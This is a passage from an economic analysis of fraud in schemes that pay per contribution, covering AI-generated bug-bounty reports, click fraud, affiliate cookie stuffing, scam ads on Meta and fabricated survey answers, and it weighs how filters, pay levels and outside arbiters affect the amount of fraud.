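curl no longer pays people who find real vulnerabilities, but it still credits them, and that credit can help a career or advertise a security product. Under the rule from the second section, a submission is worth sending if p × R > c. Credit keeps R above zero, so a good researcher with cheap tools may still find a report worthwhile, but credit offers less to someone who only wants quick cash.

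### Checking HackerOne's figures

The largest published counts come from Rice (2026), *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. HackerOne, which Rice co-founded, received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. The valid share stayed at roughly 25%.

If exactly 25% of reports were valid in both years, valid reports also rose 76%, from about 6,700 to 11,700, as did invalid reports, from about 20,000 to 35,200. Rice emphasizes the 5,000 additional valid reports, but reviewers also had about 15,000 additional invalid ones to read.

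The 76% rise in valid reports is fairly sensitive to how "roughly" is interpreted. Valid reports rose by 62% if the valid share slipped from 26% to 24%, and by 91% if it climbed from 24% to 26%, but the increase is large in every case. Serious flaws increased even more, because the share of valid findings that HackerOne rated high or critical grew from its usual 26–28% to 32%. If valid reports rose by 76%, the number of serious flaws about doubled from a year before.

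A platform-wide average can hide large differences between programs. curl's valid rate was below 5% in 2025, while HackerOne's was about 25%. Lee writes that the surge affected public programs more than private ones, because anyone with a tool can submit to a public program. HackerOne also sells help with checking reports and fixing bugs, so it benefits when customers believe that the reports are real and that they can't handle them all themselves.

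Some of its claims are clearly oversimplified. Lee's timeline calls January 2026 the "human-only submission era", but curl had complained about AI-generated reports long before then, and one in six of Wordfence's reporters already said they used AI.

Volume has continued to grow, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 130% higher than a year earlier. Lee says the ratio of good reports to bad was improving, though he gives no figure. HackerOne's own AI agents now process almost half of all reports. They close clear cases such as spam and duplicates, and a person reviews the decision if the researcher objects. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simple decisions. This lowers the average reading time, but mostly by removing reports that were already quick to dismiss, and a person still has to review the convincing ones.

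Repairs have grown much more slowly than findings. Rice reports that HackerOne's customers fixed 19% more vulnerabilities than a year before. If they had fixed all of every 100 valid reports then, they would now receive 176 and fix 119, adding 57 to the backlog. Customers fix critical flaws in a median of less than 15 days, so the backlog probably contains mainly less urgent ones.

### When genuine reports become cheap

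A reward for finding a flaw makes the most sense when the company wouldn't otherwise learn of it. If dozens of people run similar tools on the same code, somebody will probably report the flaw anyway, and the company is paying only for a slightly earlier warning. Lee says open-source programs receive more duplicates for this reason. An early warning may still be valuable, since attackers can run the same tools.

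The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded program that had paid for curl's rewards, paused in March because repairs couldn't keep up with discoveries. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for discoveries and 20% for repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, which has no budget of its own for them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says the project still accepts reports.

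#### Lower prices

GitHub (2026) kept paying for reports but split its bug bounty into two programs. From July 27, anyone can report flaws through the public program, and researchers with a proven record can earn three to four times as much in an invitation-only one.

| Severity of flaw | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
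| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public bug bounty rates are at most half of what it paid before, when a critical flaw earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

A lower bounty does little to deter junk reports that cost cents to generate, so GitHub also limits submissions from people without a record of good reports. The lower bounty is easier to defend for genuine reports. A researcher who values a day at $400 would lose money by spending it on a $250 flaw, but would come out ahead if an AI tool found the same flaw in half an hour. A researcher who still needs the whole day will leave unless they can reach the higher tier.

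One way to qualify for that tier is to find seven low-severity flaws. Those earn $1,750 at the public rates and would earn $7,000 at the higher ones, so a newcomer in effect gives up $5,250 to qualify for better pay later. A qualified account is then worth keeping, unlike the throwaway accounts that make most online schemes that pay by volume easy to abuse.

SecurityWeek (2026) reports that Google has lowered its rewards for many Chrome flaws but expects its total rewards for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. If the average reward fell by half, Google would have to pay for more than twice as many flaws to reach that total. Part of the growth may come from Android, though, where Google raised rewards.

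Google now also asks for short reports containing little more than a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that makes the flaw appear, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). Polished prose used to suggest that someone had worked on a report, but it now takes almost no effort to produce. A working reproducer is harder to fake, and a reviewer can run it instead of reading a long argument.

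#### Apple's cap

Apple limited the number of reports rather than the price it pays for them. Since June it has capped how many reports a researcher can have open at once, as 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* describes. Researchers who reach the cap must wait 30 days, but they can ask for a higher cap. Apple confirmed the change to the Financial Times.

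The cap soon blocked reports from a productive and honest team. Bynario, a security firm with seven researchers, had reported eight flaws to Apple the year before. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). When Bynario tried to report five of them, Apple's system initially rejected them. One of the five was a way to take full control of a Mac, worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple contacted the firm later.

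Fifty findings in three weeks is about 100 times the weekly rate of eight reports in a year. This comparison overstates the software's advantage because findings and reports are different measures, and Bynario may have spent little of the previous year on Apple.

One advantage of a cap over a price cut is that a researcher with 50 flaws and room for five reports has a reason to pick the five worst. This moves some of the sorting from Apple to the person who knows the findings best. But it works only if the researcher can judge severity, and someone with several accounts can get around the cap. The cap also delays real reports while attackers may be looking for the same flaws.

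#### Forty-five findings at once

At the end of October 2026, curl joined a free scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic. On November 5 the service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in one email. Nobody asked for a reward. Anthropic's analysis rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the others as low. The team had not yet examined the 23 ordinary bugs when Stenberg wrote *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

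The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They judged 36 findings to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. The change recommended in that last finding would have created the vulnerability it described.

The valid rate of this batch was 11% if only vulnerabilities count, but 91% if any real problem does. Neither rate describes the batch well, because the reports were mostly accurate but described problems that no user had run into, many of which would probably never cause trouble in practice. curl had also become stricter about what qualifies as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowers the valid rate even if the reports stay the same. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if future findings were as trivial.

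The same service had been far more useful in September. An Anthropic researcher used it to find a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it. That finding may be worth more than all 45 in the November batch, but at a flat rate per report the batch would earn 45 times as much. Bounties reduce this problem by paying more for severe flaws, but someone then has to judge the severity, which AI tools still do badly.

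### Paying for repairs

Confirming a flaw is only part of the maintainer's work. For a real vulnerability, Stenberg also lists writing the fix, finding which version introduced the flaw, explaining it in a public notice, and discussing all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. These steps remain even when flaws are easier to find.

Suppose a team receives reports of eight flaws a week but can fix only five, so its backlog grows by three a week. Paying $500 for a ninth report doesn't improve security that week unless the flaw is more serious than one of the five the team would otherwise fix. If the same $500 could pay for one more repair, the backlog would grow by only two. The backlog makes another report less valuable, even when the report is genuine.

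The Internet Bug Bounty's old split paid projects little for reviewing reports. If a project received 20% and the finder 80%, a typical curl reward of $1,220 to the finder would have come with $305 for the project. For 10 to 80 hours of review, that is about $4 to $30 an hour, and the fix would still be unpaid. Reversing the shares would give the project $1,220 and the finder $305, which may be enough for someone whose tools do most of the searching.

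Some payers have started to move in this direction. When Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source software, it pointed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to that software. Google also pays extra for some reports that include a proposed fix, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague expects payouts to fall for simple flaws and rise for finding complex flaws and guiding critical fixes.

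Paying outsiders for each fix could recreate the original problem, since software can generate fixes too. A fix is easier to test than a claim, because the reviewer can run the reproducer before and after applying it. But a fix that stops one attack may break something else or leave a similar flaw nearby. Some of the fixes in Anthropic's November batch were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. A payer could pay only for fixes that the maintainers accept, but the maintainers would then have another queue to read.

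The alternative is to pay the maintainers for their time. Barzel's theory predicts this kind of payment when output is hard to judge, and it is more practical for maintainers than for anonymous contributors because maintainers are few, known and already trusted. They would have no reason to prefer ten trivial fixes to one difficult one. They might also reject more reports, which would help if the reports were trivial but could otherwise mean losing useful ones.

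curl has found another way to get help, at some cost to its users. Since October 26 it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Attackers can read the reports as well, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them a little more time to exploit minor flaws.

He would prefer that the companies using curl pay for more developers. Most pay nothing because they receive the fixes either way. During the July pause, curl promised to keep supporting its paying customers. That gave worried companies a good reason to become customers, but none did.

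## Why payers and intermediaries tolerate fraud

Software companies noticed false bug reports quickly because their own staff had to read them. Advertisers see false clicks only as part of a total on an invoice, and the firm that sends the invoice has earned money from those clicks.

The most obvious motive for tolerating fraud is that the intermediary takes a share of the payment for every counted unit. Employees may also welcome false units if their bosses judge them by volume. A company with neither motive may still let some fraud through because catching the last of it would cost more than the fraud itself does. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these three reasons apart, since each results in weak filtering.

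### Does an ad network gain from false clicks?

In the auction model, false clicks can raise a search engine's revenue when one advertiser values the slot far more than the others do. Wilbur and Zhu therefore suspect that an engine might police clicks on generic phrases, which many firms want, more strictly than clicks on brand names. They cite a hotel chain that spent $61.71 on ads for each reservation from generic phrases and $2.76 for each one from phrases containing a brand name. Even if false clicks had doubled the brand-name figure to $5.52, the chain would have had little reason to stop advertising.

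Other models suggest that intermediaries have reasons not to tolerate fraud. In *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, Mungamuru and Weis (2008) model websites, ad networks and advertisers, and conclude that networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Weis worked at Google, so he had a stake in the answer. Asdemir and colleagues find that the effect on other players' behavior deters a search engine from labelling too few clicks as invalid, presumably because honest websites earn less when cheats go unpunished.

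Dritsoula and Musacchio's *A Game of Clicks* builds on Mungamuru and Weis's work and spells out the assumptions behind it. These are that advertisers know what share of the clicks they pay for is real and adjust their bids to keep a fixed return, and that networks compete for websites, which can choose between them.

A small example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a network delivers 900 real clicks and 100 false ones. Each real click is worth $1 to advertisers, and the network keeps 32% of what they pay.

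| Situation | Network's income without a filter | Network's income with a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers think every click is real | $320 | $288 |
| Advertisers know the share of false clicks | $288 | $288 |
| They know, and filtering attracts websites with 300 more real clicks | $288 | $384 |

If advertisers suspect nothing, filtering costs the network $32. If they know the share of false clicks, they adjust their bids and pay $900 in total whether or not the network filters. In that case, filtering raises honest websites' income from $551 to $612, so a network can use it to draw them away from a rival.

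So networks profit from fighting fraud if advertisers can see it and if honest websites or advertisers can switch to another network. Wilbur and Zhu's model meets neither condition, because it has only one search engine and its advertisers don't know in advance how much fraud they will get.

In practice, advertisers have little information about which clicks are invalid. Kshetri reports that Google maintained that the invalid clicks it failed to catch in advance made up less than 0.02% of all clicks, while advertisers such as Expedia and Hewlett-Packard believed that more got through. Google gave advertisers totals but did not tell them whether it had judged a particular click valid. It had a good reason for secrecy, since explaining the filter would help cheats get past it. Dave, Guha and Zhang write in *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* that advertisers had no way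 to estimate the amount of click spam independently.

Advertisers also find it difficult to move their spending to another search engine. Wilbur and Zhu doubt that competition between search engines would solve the problem, because each engine reaches different people. In late 2007 Google had 64% of clicks, Yahoo 22% and Microsoft 6%. An advertiser that left Google over fraud would have lost access to almost two-thirds of clicks, so it would usually do better to stay and bid less.

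Dritsoula and Musacchio assume that both networks receive the same mix of real and false clicks, but dishonest websites can switch networks too, and they would prefer the more lenient one. Advertisers would bid less on that network if they could see the difference, but otherwise it would just have more clicks to sell.

The optimistic models fit a large advertiser that tracks sales from each source and can shift its budget. Wilbur and Zhu's model seems closer to the situation of a small shop or a company bidding on its own name.

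### "Let it happen"

Eric Schmidt made his claim that the market corrects itself at a question-and-answer session at Stanford in March 2006. Asked whether click fraud threatened the whole business and whether it had an economic solution as well as technical ones, he replied that there was "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". The remark spread widely after a blogger quoted it that July.

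Ghosemajumder (2006) replied for Google on July 14 in *"Let click fraud happen"?*, writing that Schmidt had been speaking hypothetically. Schmidt had first asked the audience to imagine that Google did not police click fraud, then called it "a bad thing" that the company tries to detect and eliminate. A Search Engine Watch writer listened to the recording and agreed in *Google: No, We Don't Let Click Fraud Happen* (2006) that the context was important.

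In the same answer, Schmidt said Google fights click fraud partly because it causes problems "before the advertiser sees it". This matters because bids correct themselves only once advertisers know how much fraud there is, and the economic models differ on this point. Google's finance chief, George Reyes, had sounded more worried the year before. Wilbur and Zhu quote him as saying that something had to be done "really, really quickly" because click fraud might threaten the company's business model.

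Google was already settling a lawsuit over the issue when Schmidt spoke. Lane's Gifts, a gift shop, had sued in Arkansas in February 2005. Wong (2006), in *Lane's Gifts v. Google*, announced an agreement with the plaintiffs in March 2006, and a judge approved the $90 million deal in July. The deal included $60 million in advertising credits and $30 million in legal fees (Boulton, 2006, *Green Lights For Google's Click Fraud Settlement*).

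Google's click fraud settlement gave advertisers credits worth $4.50 for every $1,000 they had spent over four and a half years, and only the lawyers received cash (JURIST's *Judge approves $90M settlement in Google 'click fraud' lawsuit* (2006)). An advertiser that had spent $10,000 therefore got $45 to spend on more Google ads. It would have lost $100 if 1% of its clicks had been false and Google had missed them, or $1,000 if 10% had been. The court received more than 70 objections, and smaller companies complained that they lacked the resources to prove their losses, according to the Associated Press' *Google settles 'click' fraud suit for $90 million* (2006).

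At that rate, $60 million in credits corresponds to about $13 billion of advertising. A penalty of less than half a percent of sales would not make a network change its filter if fraud brought in more than the penalty, but we can't tell from the settlement alone whether it did.

The case also produced an outside assessment of the filter, Tuzhilin's *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, which judged Google's efforts against click fraud reasonable. Tuzhilin visited Google three times and interviewed more than a dozen employees. Google had about a dozen engineers and two dozen investigators working on the problem. His conclusion is evidence that Google did not simply let fraud happen. But he relied on what Google showed and told him, and a reasonable effort may still miss a lot of fraud.

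### When false sales make a manager look good

Affiliate marketing was supposed to remove the risk of false clicks. A merchant pays another website, the affiliate, only when a customer it referred buys something. The affiliate's link places a cookie, a small file, on the customer's computer, and the merchant uses it to work out who earned the commission. Cheats therefore try to get a cookie onto the computers of people who were already going to buy. The merchant then pays commission on a real sale that the affiliate did nothing to bring about.

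The best-known case involved Shawn Hogan, eBay's highest-paid affiliate. He ran an ad network and altered its code so that people received an eBay cookie just by viewing a page in the network. Prosecutors said eBay paid him more than $15 million in 2006 and 2007 (Edelman and Brandi 2015, *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*). eBay's second-largest affiliate, Brian Dunning, received more than $5 million and faced similar charges. Both men allegedly avoided placing cookies in areas where they thought investigators worked. Both pleaded guilty, and Hogan went to prison for five months and Dunning for 15.

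On paper, the two were eBay's most successful affiliates. A manager has little reason to question results like these. Edelman and Brandi mention bonuses such as $10,000 for making an affiliate program grow by 10%. Suppose a program brings in $1 million of sales at a 10% commission, and a cheat then claims credit for another $100,000 that would have come in anyway. The company sells nothing extra, but it pays the cheat $10,000 in commission and the manager a $10,000 bonus, which the manager would lose by discovering the fraud in time.

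#### Who misses what

Edelman and Brandi tested how well different kinds of managers keep cheats out of affiliate programs. In early 2012 they had software browse the web as a shopper would, loading more than two million pages and looking for fraud against 4,523 merchants. The software found 18,264 cases, about four per merchant. They compared merchants whose own staff ran the program with those that used an outside specialist firm or the affiliate network, which also tracks the sales.

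Edelman and Brandi looked for four practices. Adware is software that detects when a shopper visits a merchant's site and redirects them through the cheat's link. Cookie stuffing is what Hogan did. Typosquatting means registering a misspelling of the merchant's web address and forwarding visitors who mistype it. Loyalty software offers rewards for shopping but claims commissions even on purchases by people who never signed up for them. The industry generally regards adware and cookie stuffing as clear violations but disagrees about the other two. Both researchers consider all four contrary to merchants' interests.

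| Practice | Network, compared with in-house staff | Outside specialist, compared with in-house staff |
|---|---|---|
| Adware | Less | No clear difference |
| Cookie stuffing | No clear difference | Less |
| Typosquatting | More | No clear difference |
| Loyalty software | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In-house staff were worse at catching some hidden fraud, probably because they saw only their own program while outsiders could compare many merchants. Networks had the best information but let through more typosquatting, which is caught more through willingness to object than through detective work. The networks' fees help explain this. In Edelman and Brandi's example, a decision that raises a merchant's costs by a dollar earns an outside specialist 20 cents and a network 50 cents.

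Typosquatting made up about 80% of the cases, so merchants that left management to the network suffered more fraud overall. The difference was only 0.2 to 0.4 observed cases per merchant, but Edelman and Brandi think their search found at most a tenth of the fraud.

These results support the first motive better than the second. They show that firms with a larger share of the spending object less, but they don't compare managers who have growth bonuses with managers who don't. The evidence on the effect of judging people by volume is mostly individual cases. The LinkShare network gave awards to its fastest-growing affiliates and had to take them back three times in a row because the winners were stuffing cookies.

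#### Uber's missing effect

Uber paid mobile ad networks to persuade people to install its app. In 2017 its marketing staff began switching ads off. Kevin Frisch, who ran that part of its marketing, later said Uber had cut about $100 million from an annual budget of $150 million with almost no change in how many riders installed the app. The networks had apparently been getting credit for installs that would have happened anyway.

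In 2017, Uber sued Fetch Media, the agency that had bought many of the ads, and in 2019 it sued five ad networks. It alleged that they had charged for false clicks or for installs they had not caused. Fetch denied wrongdoing. Phunware, another advertising company, sued Uber over unpaid bills. Uber countersued for fraud, and the two settled in 2020.

The unchanged number of installs doesn't prove fraud, because legitimate ads can also be useless. Either way, the people spending tens of millions of dollars a year had thought it was money well spent. A rising number of installs credited to ads makes a marketing department look productive, and nobody in it gains much by showing that the installs would have happened without the ads.

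Wilbur (2023), in *Revealed Preference and Welfare Considerations in Online Advertising Markets*, argues that most advertisers' continued buying doesn't show that fraud is minor. Their spending doesn't reliably show what they value, partly because the incentives of those involved diverge and partly because an ad's effects are so hard to measure. He makes a possible exception for advertisers that want measurable results, buy their own ads and try to estimate the additional sales. Uber also wanted measurable results, but it did not find the fraud until it switched the ads off.

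### The cost of catching the rest

Payers and intermediaries would tolerate some fraud even if everyone wanted to stop it. *Online Advertising Fraud* (Daswani, Mysen and colleagues, 2008), written by Google's ad-traffic specialists, describes the goal as making an attack cost more than it earns, and does not claim to eliminate fraud. A stricter filter also rejects more honest clicks. When it rejects one, the visitor still reaches the advertiser's page and may buy something, but the advertiser pays nothing and the website that showed the ad earns nothing.

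In Dritsoula and Musacchio's model, this cost can rise quickly. A filter that catches a share t of the false clicks also rejects a share t^(1/α) of the real ones, and a lower α means a better filter. The table uses α = 0.2, the better of the two filters in their numerical example, so the share of real clicks lost is t⁵. It assumes 800 real clicks worth $1 each to advertisers and 200 false ones. Advertisers get the same 800 real visitors in every row, so they always pay $800.

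| False clicks caught | Real clicks rejected | Price per charged click | Part of the $800 earned by honest websites' clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0.80 | $640 |
| 50% | 25 | $0.91 | $709 |
| 80% | 262 | $1.38 | $745 |
| 90% | 472 | $2.30 | $754 |

Catching the first half of the fraud moves $69 to honest websites and rejects 25 real clicks. Raising the share caught from 80% to 90% moves only another $9 and rejects 210 more real clicks. In the model, even that is worth doing because higher prices more than make up for the rejected clicks, so both networks end up rejecting almost all clicks and charging an enormous price for the few that remain.

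No real network behaves like this, because wrongly rejecting a click has costs that the model leaves out. The website's owner may complain or leave, and an unlucky small site could lose most of its income even if honest websites gain on average. If these omitted costs to the network and the websites come to just five cents per wrongly rejected click, going from 80% to 90% is no longer worthwhile. The curve is assumed, not measured, and real filters may do much better. But Min Chen, who has modelled the same trade-off, also says that trying to catch all fraud means misjudging a lot of honest traffic (George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug*).

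Payers face a similar calculation. Kshetri writes that detection tools cost up to several thousand dollars a month and that small businesses were forced to accept false clicks as a cost of doing business. If 15% of an advertiser's budget goes to false clicks, a $2,000-a-month tool that recovers all of that money still can't pay for itself until the advertiser spends more than $13,000 a month.

This is the most defensible reason for tolerating fraud, but it depends on the cost of faking. Daswani and colleagues calculated that a person who clicked every ten seconds for ten cents would make $36 an hour, but only $1.80 an hour at one cent every 20 seconds. The lower rate might deter many people but not a program, so a filter strict enough for human clickers can be much too lenient for software.

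Concern for honest websites is also a convenient excuse for a company with another motive. An ad network that profits from false clicks could set the same threshold and give the same explanation as one that worries about honest websites.

### Scam advertisers on Meta

Documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, give a rare view of how a large intermediary weighs these things. In this case the payers commit the fraud, rather than the contributors. They spend real money on ads that swindle the people who see them. Meta earns from each ad it shows, as an ad network does from each click it counts, so it has to decide how much of the income from these ads to give up.

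Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The company banned an advertiser only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices, which discouraged some of them and brought in more from the rest. According to a document from early 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over half a year.

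Meta said the documents gave a selective picture. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate ads, and said the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025.

A 95% threshold can be reasonable if a wrongful ban does great harm to an honest business. If Meta had only been weighing wrongful bans against missed fraudsters, the threshold would mean that it considered a wrongful ban 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place. That ratio is hard to justify by the harm to advertisers alone when the calculation leaves out the people who lose money to scams. A cap on lost revenue is even harder to explain as concern for honest advertisers, because it limits the removal of obvious scams as much as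 doubtful ones.

### Selling answers nobody gave

An intermediary can go beyond tolerating fraud and produce the fraudulent contributions itself. In April 2025, US prosecutors in New Hampshire announced charges against eight people connected with Op4G and Slice, two companies that sold survey answers to market researchers. The indictment alleges that clients paid about $10 million for fraudulent data. The companies allegedly paid people to pose as the kinds of respondents clients had asked for, told them how to pass the screening questions and had them disguise their locations.

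A seller has a stronger incentive to fabricate answers than to tolerate fraudulent respondents, because it also keeps most of the respondent's pay. If a client pays $5 for a completed survey and an honest respondent gets $1.50, the seller keeps $3.50. With a program like Westwood's, which costs about five cents per survey to run, it would keep $4.95. Software would also make such a scheme easier to hide, because it would replace the people who allegedly filled in these surveys, all of whom were possible witnesses.

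Checks on respondents offer a client little protection when the seller runs them. A panel company that wants to pass off its own answers as real can exempt those answers from every check it runs. If it has seen the client's own checks before, it also knows which ones the client will apply later.

### What ends tolerance

Exposure has changed some firms' behavior, though less than one might expect. In the summer of 2006, soon after the release of Tuzhilin's report, Google announced that it would show advertisers how many invalid clicks it had found on their ads (Cutts, *Independent report on invalid clicks released*). In August it joined an industry group to define what counts as a valid click (Ghosemajumder, 2006, *Creating standards for clicks*). The timing suggests that the lawsuit and the bad publicity helped. But the new figures covered only clicks that Google had caught, so an advertiser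 that saw 50 invalid clicks still couldn't tell whether the filter had missed five others or 500.

Well-known firms have more to lose if fraud is exposed. Kshetri reports lower rates of click fraud at Google and Yahoo than at smaller search companies, and suggests that the smaller ones attract less attention from journalists. Larger firms can also afford better filters, so reputation may explain only part of the gap. Some advertisers used the smaller companies anyway because their clicks were cheaper.

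Liability deters fraud only if the expected penalty exceeds the income from it. According to Reuters, Meta expected regulatory fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. The Lane's Gifts credits were also small relative to the income involved. Criminal charges are different because a company can't treat an executive's prison sentence as a business expense, but prosecutors have to prove intent. Intent is easier to prove against someone who allegedly fabricated answers than against a firm whose filter was too lenient.

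Losing a customer can cost an intermediary much more than a fine. Commission Junction, eBay's affiliate network, once publicly listed a fee of $30 per $100 of commission. At that rate, it would have earned about $6 million on Hogan's and Dunning's $20 million in commissions, although a client as large as eBay may well have paid less. After eBay discovered the fraud, it ended its seven-year relationship with the network, which also lost its income from eBay's honest affiliates. Edelman and Brandi think fear of such losses is why networks exclude obvious cheats at all. Merchants rarely leave over typosquatting, which may be why networks let more of it through.

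But a payer can't leave over fraud it hasn't noticed, and Uber noticed the fraud in its advertising almost by accident. It started switching off ads in 2017 after people complained of seeing them on Breitbart, a right-wing news site where Uber had asked not to advertise.

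## Checking contributions and contributors

A payer who wants less fraud will usually start with a filter. Suppose the filter stops 95% of false items and wrongly rejects 2% of honest ones. If 900 honest items and 100 false ones arrive, 882 honest ones and five false ones pass, so about 0.6% of what passes is false. If 2,000 false items arrive with the same 900 honest ones, 100 false ones pass and the share rises to about 10%, even though the filter's error rates haven't changed.

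In general, if H honest and F false items arrive,

false items passed / honest items passed = (F/H) × (1 − s)/(1 − y)

where s is the share of false items that the filter stops and y is the share of honest ones it rejects. This filter cuts the ratio to about a twentieth. Twenty times as many false items therefore put the payer back where it would have been with the original 100 and no filter at all. To return to 0.6%, the filter would have to let through one false item in 400 instead of one in 20.

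A second filter could achieve that if it caught 95% of the false items that the first one missed. It would probably catch far fewer if both filters checked the same thing, such as wording, because an item that gets past one would often get past the other.

A payer who looks only at rejected items can be misled. With ten false items, about two-thirds of the rejected items would be honest. With 100, 18 of the 113 rejected items are honest, or 16%. With 2,000, the same 18 make up less than 1%, so the rejections look more accurate even though more fraud is getting through.

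### Why stricter filtering may need higher pay

Many filters give each item a score and reject those above a threshold. Some real items score as badly as false ones, so a stricter threshold catches more of both. Chen, Kumar and Ray (2026), in *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, model an ad network that chooses both how strict to be and how much to pay websites. A dishonest website in their model makes

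x = p(1 − s − ds)/2c

false clicks. Here p is the pay per counted click, s is the share of false clicks the network catches, d is the penalty for each caught click as a multiple of p, and c determines how fast the cost of faking rises. Higher pay and cheaper faking increase fraud, and stricter detection reduces it.

In the model, the network sometimes does better to raise its pay than to cut it as it tightens its filter. The appendix works through two cases that differ only in the quality of the detector. The table gives the results for websites that the network has classified as honest, some of them wrongly. Amounts are in the model's own units, and the second and fourth rows are calculated from its formulas.

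| | Weaker detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| False clicks caught | None | 76% |
| Real clicks rejected | None | 25% |
| Pay per counted click | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| Honest website's income per real click, after penalties | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| False clicks per dishonest website | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the weaker detector, the network checks only the websites it already suspects. The better detector makes it worthwhile to check the others too, but it still rejects a quarter of their real clicks. At the old rate of pay, honest websites would then earn only 0.50 per real click, and many would leave. The higher rate more than makes up for the rejected clicks. It also gives cheats more reason to fake clicks, but the network now rejects most of their false clicks, so they make fewer.

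Raising the reward helps honest contributors more than cheats. In the earlier bug bounty example, a stricter filter cut the researcher's chance of earning $500 from 90% to 75%. That lowered the expected payment to $375, too little for a day of work worth $400. Raising the reward to $540 lifts the expected payment to $405, so the researcher comes back. For a cheat whose reports each have a 0.1% chance of earning the reward, the raise adds four cents per report.

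Chen, Kumar and Ray chose their numbers to illustrate the effect, not to match a real network. In their simulations, pay eventually falls again as the detector keeps improving.

#### Fewer cheats, more fraud

The model also shows that removing some dishonest websites can increase fraud. Chen explains in the George Mason University article that a network with fewer dishonest websites may no longer need such a strict filter, and a more lenient one encourages the remaining ones to commit much more fraud.

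Suppose each dishonest website would make 1,000 false clicks if nobody checked, and the penalty is 5% of the pay. When the network catches 80% of false clicks, the formula gives 160 false clicks per website, or 1,600 from ten websites. If the network expels five of them and then relaxes its filter so that it catches only 50%, the other five make 475 each, or about 2,400. Any catch rate below about 65% would leave more false clicks than before the five were expelled.

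This might still be profitable for the network, because a more lenient filter also rejects fewer real clicks. The model doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it suggests that a payer should track the amount of fraud after a purge as well as the number of accounts closed.

### Secret rules and outside arbiters

Ad networks keep their rules for detecting invalid clicks secret because cheats could use them to avoid being caught. One simple rule counts the second click of a double-click as invalid. A cheat who knew exactly how Google defined a double-click could wait just long enough between clicks. But advertisers who don't know the rules can't easily judge how strict a network is, so they can't tell what they are paying for. NYU Stern's summary of Tuzhilin's report on Google calls this dilemma the fundamental problem of paying by the click.

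Keeping the checking rules secret gives only partial protection, because each decision reveals something about them. Bugcrowd, the bug bounty platform, linked some of its worst accounts to security organizations that seemed to be training AI systems. These organizations repeatedly sent thin reports from several accounts, apparently so that their software could learn from the decisions of Bugcrowd's paid reviewers which findings count as valid.

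An outside arbiter can examine disputed cases without publishing the rules. Chen, Jacob and colleagues (2015), in *Can Payment-per-Click Induce Improvements in Click Fraud Identification Technologies?*, model a three-stage process. The ad network first sorts the clicks into valid and invalid, and the advertiser then does the same with different software. If they disagree, the network investigates further and makes the final decision.

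When that last investigation is expensive, as is likely if it needs human experts, neither the network nor the advertiser gains by improving its own detection, even at a price per click designed to encourage good work. Giving the final decision to a third party can give both a reason to improve. It would also have the more obvious benefit that the network no longer judges its own invoices.

Arbiters still have to find the fraud, but *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) points out that competent ad fraud is by definition unlikely to be detected. An auditor who reports little fraud may have examined a clean network or used a weak test. Uber learned more by switching its ads off, which didn't require it to identify false clicks.

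### What a review says and who wrote it

A payer can check a contribution itself or its source. Language models have especially weakened checks on wording, because a cheat can now rewrite a text at almost no cost until it passes, but changing the apparent sender is harder.

In *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues compared the two approaches on the roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers on Facebook. They added 2,714 competing products and linked any two products that shared a reviewer. Sellers who buy reviews depend on a fairly small group of people, so their products share many reviewers and form tight clusters, whereas ordinary products get their reviews from millions of scattered customers.

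The researchers trained a program on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, using one kind of information at a time.

| Information used | Review buyers found | Other products wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% | 82% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 14% | 81% |
| Wording | 56% | 7% | 77% |
| Images | 34% | 21% | 60% |
| Everything | 83% | 12% | 86% |

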